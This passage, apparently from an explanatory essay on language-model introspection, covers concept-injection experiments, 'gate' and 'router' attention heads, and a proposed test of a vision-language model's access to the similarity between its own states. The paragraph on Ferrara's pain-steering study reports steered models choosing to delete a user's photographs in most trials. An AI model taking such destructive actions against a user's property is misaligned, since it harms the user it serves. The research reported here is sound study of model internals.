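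The same method could work for similarity. A researcher could train a model to weight hue three times as heavily as brightness when it judges which colours are alike, and then ask it what weights it uses. A correct answer could not come from knowledge of how people judge similarity. But the training might have given the model a stored fact about itself, which it could recall without monitoring any particular comparison.

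### The heads behind a report

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues traced how an injected concept leads to a report. They gave a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the altered position or "none". The text was the same whether or not they injected a concept, and they scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer the injection from its own writing. With ten possible positions, a bias towards "yes" could not produce correct answers either.

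| Model | Correct position when there was an injection | Correct "none" when there was not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These are averages over six sets of labels, and the results depended heavily on which set was used. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none.

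Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads in each model. The 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. Restoring the gate heads to their normal outputs suppressed the reports even when the router heads still carried the location. When the gate outputs came from an injection at one position and the router outputs from an injection at another, the models reported the router's position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's position in 3% to 5%.

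The researchers argue that this supports a functional kind of introspection. The model has information about an internal change, and a separate step controls whether that information reaches the answer, so the report isn't a direct translation of the injected state. They consider detecting anomalies compatible with introspection, since noticing an anomaly can be the first stage of introspecting on it.

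They also argue that the heads do more than detect that something is odd. Injecting random vectors of the same relative size did not produce a higher rate of reports than no injection did. When one of the ten words was replaced with the concept word and nothing was injected, the models named its position in at most 11% of trials.

Neither control fully answers Singh and colleagues. Zou's team kept only the 300 concepts that models located best out of a much larger vocabulary. They did not select the random vectors this way, so the comparison favours the concepts. Putting one odd word in a list is also a much weaker manipulation than telling the model in a prompt that it is obsessed with something.

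The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. These models sometimes introspect, if that means an internal change causes an accurate report through an internal route. Another definition requires a representation about another representation. A gate and a router are not enough to show that the models have one, because a network could also use two stages to process ordinary information about its input.

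A model can also fail to report a state that clearly affects it. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, steered models with 7 to 32 billion parameters along a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of other emotions and sensations. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials, although a probe could tell the pain condition from a sadness condition almost perfectly when the model began its report. Steering towards pain also changed the model's choices between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a lamp. It deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials, compared with at most 29% when steered towards sadness.

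After a small amount of training, the same models reported the injected condition correctly on every new task. The untrained models therefore had the information available but did not use it in their reports. If similarity works the same way, a model's failure to report how two of its states are related would be poor evidence that it could not do so.

### A test for similarity

These experiments suggest how to test whether a model can report that two of its own states are alike. A researcher could adapt Zou and colleagues' task by showing a VLM ten numbered pairs of green squares, with the two greens in every pair equally far apart. At one randomly chosen pair, the researcher would make one of three changes:

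- Edit the hidden states for the second square so that they move towards those for the first, and leave the pictures alone.
- Change the second square's colour in the picture so that it is closer to the first, and edit nothing.
- Edit the hidden states for both squares by the same amount in the same direction, so that the difference between them stays the same.

Other trials would have no change. The researcher would first ask which pair is most alike and adjust the new colour until the model picked the changed pair equally often after each of the first two changes. The apparent similarity of the squares would then not indicate which of these two changes had occurred.

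The informative question is in which pair, if any, an edit to the model's own states brought the two squares closer together. Three kinds of model would answer it differently when the change is at pair 6:

| Change at pair 6 | Responds only to similarity | Detects any edited state | Tracks edits to the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit brings the states together | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| New colour has the same effect | 6 | None | None |
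| Edit moves both states equally | None | 6 | None |

A model that only detected that something was odd might also pick out pair 6 after the colour change, because that pair would differ from the other nine. Editing the two states to push them apart would be a further check, since a model that tracks the relation between them should not report that they moved closer.

The edits also need to disturb the model equally. Ferrara scaled random edits until they changed next-token probabilities as much as the pain direction did, to within 3%. The same adjustment would prevent a model from identifying the first kind of edit just because it was more disruptive than the third.

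As in the experiment on two greens, the edit must not reproduce the effect of a new colour on every token, because no model could then tell the edit from a new colour. The researcher therefore has to edit at a layer where other tokens already carry information about the original colour, and confirm with a probe that they do. Otherwise, the model's failure would not be evidence about its ability to introspect.

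A model that passed would have shown privileged access to a relation between its states, but it could still be following a narrow rule, such as naming the pair whose states disagree with information elsewhere in the network. Singh and colleagues suggest several signs that a model is doing more than this. The ability should extend to other cases of the same kind, such as pairs of shapes or words, and should not depend on a superficial cue such as the length of the hidden state. The model should also use the information; for example, after finding the edited pair, it might become less confident that the two squares are really alike.
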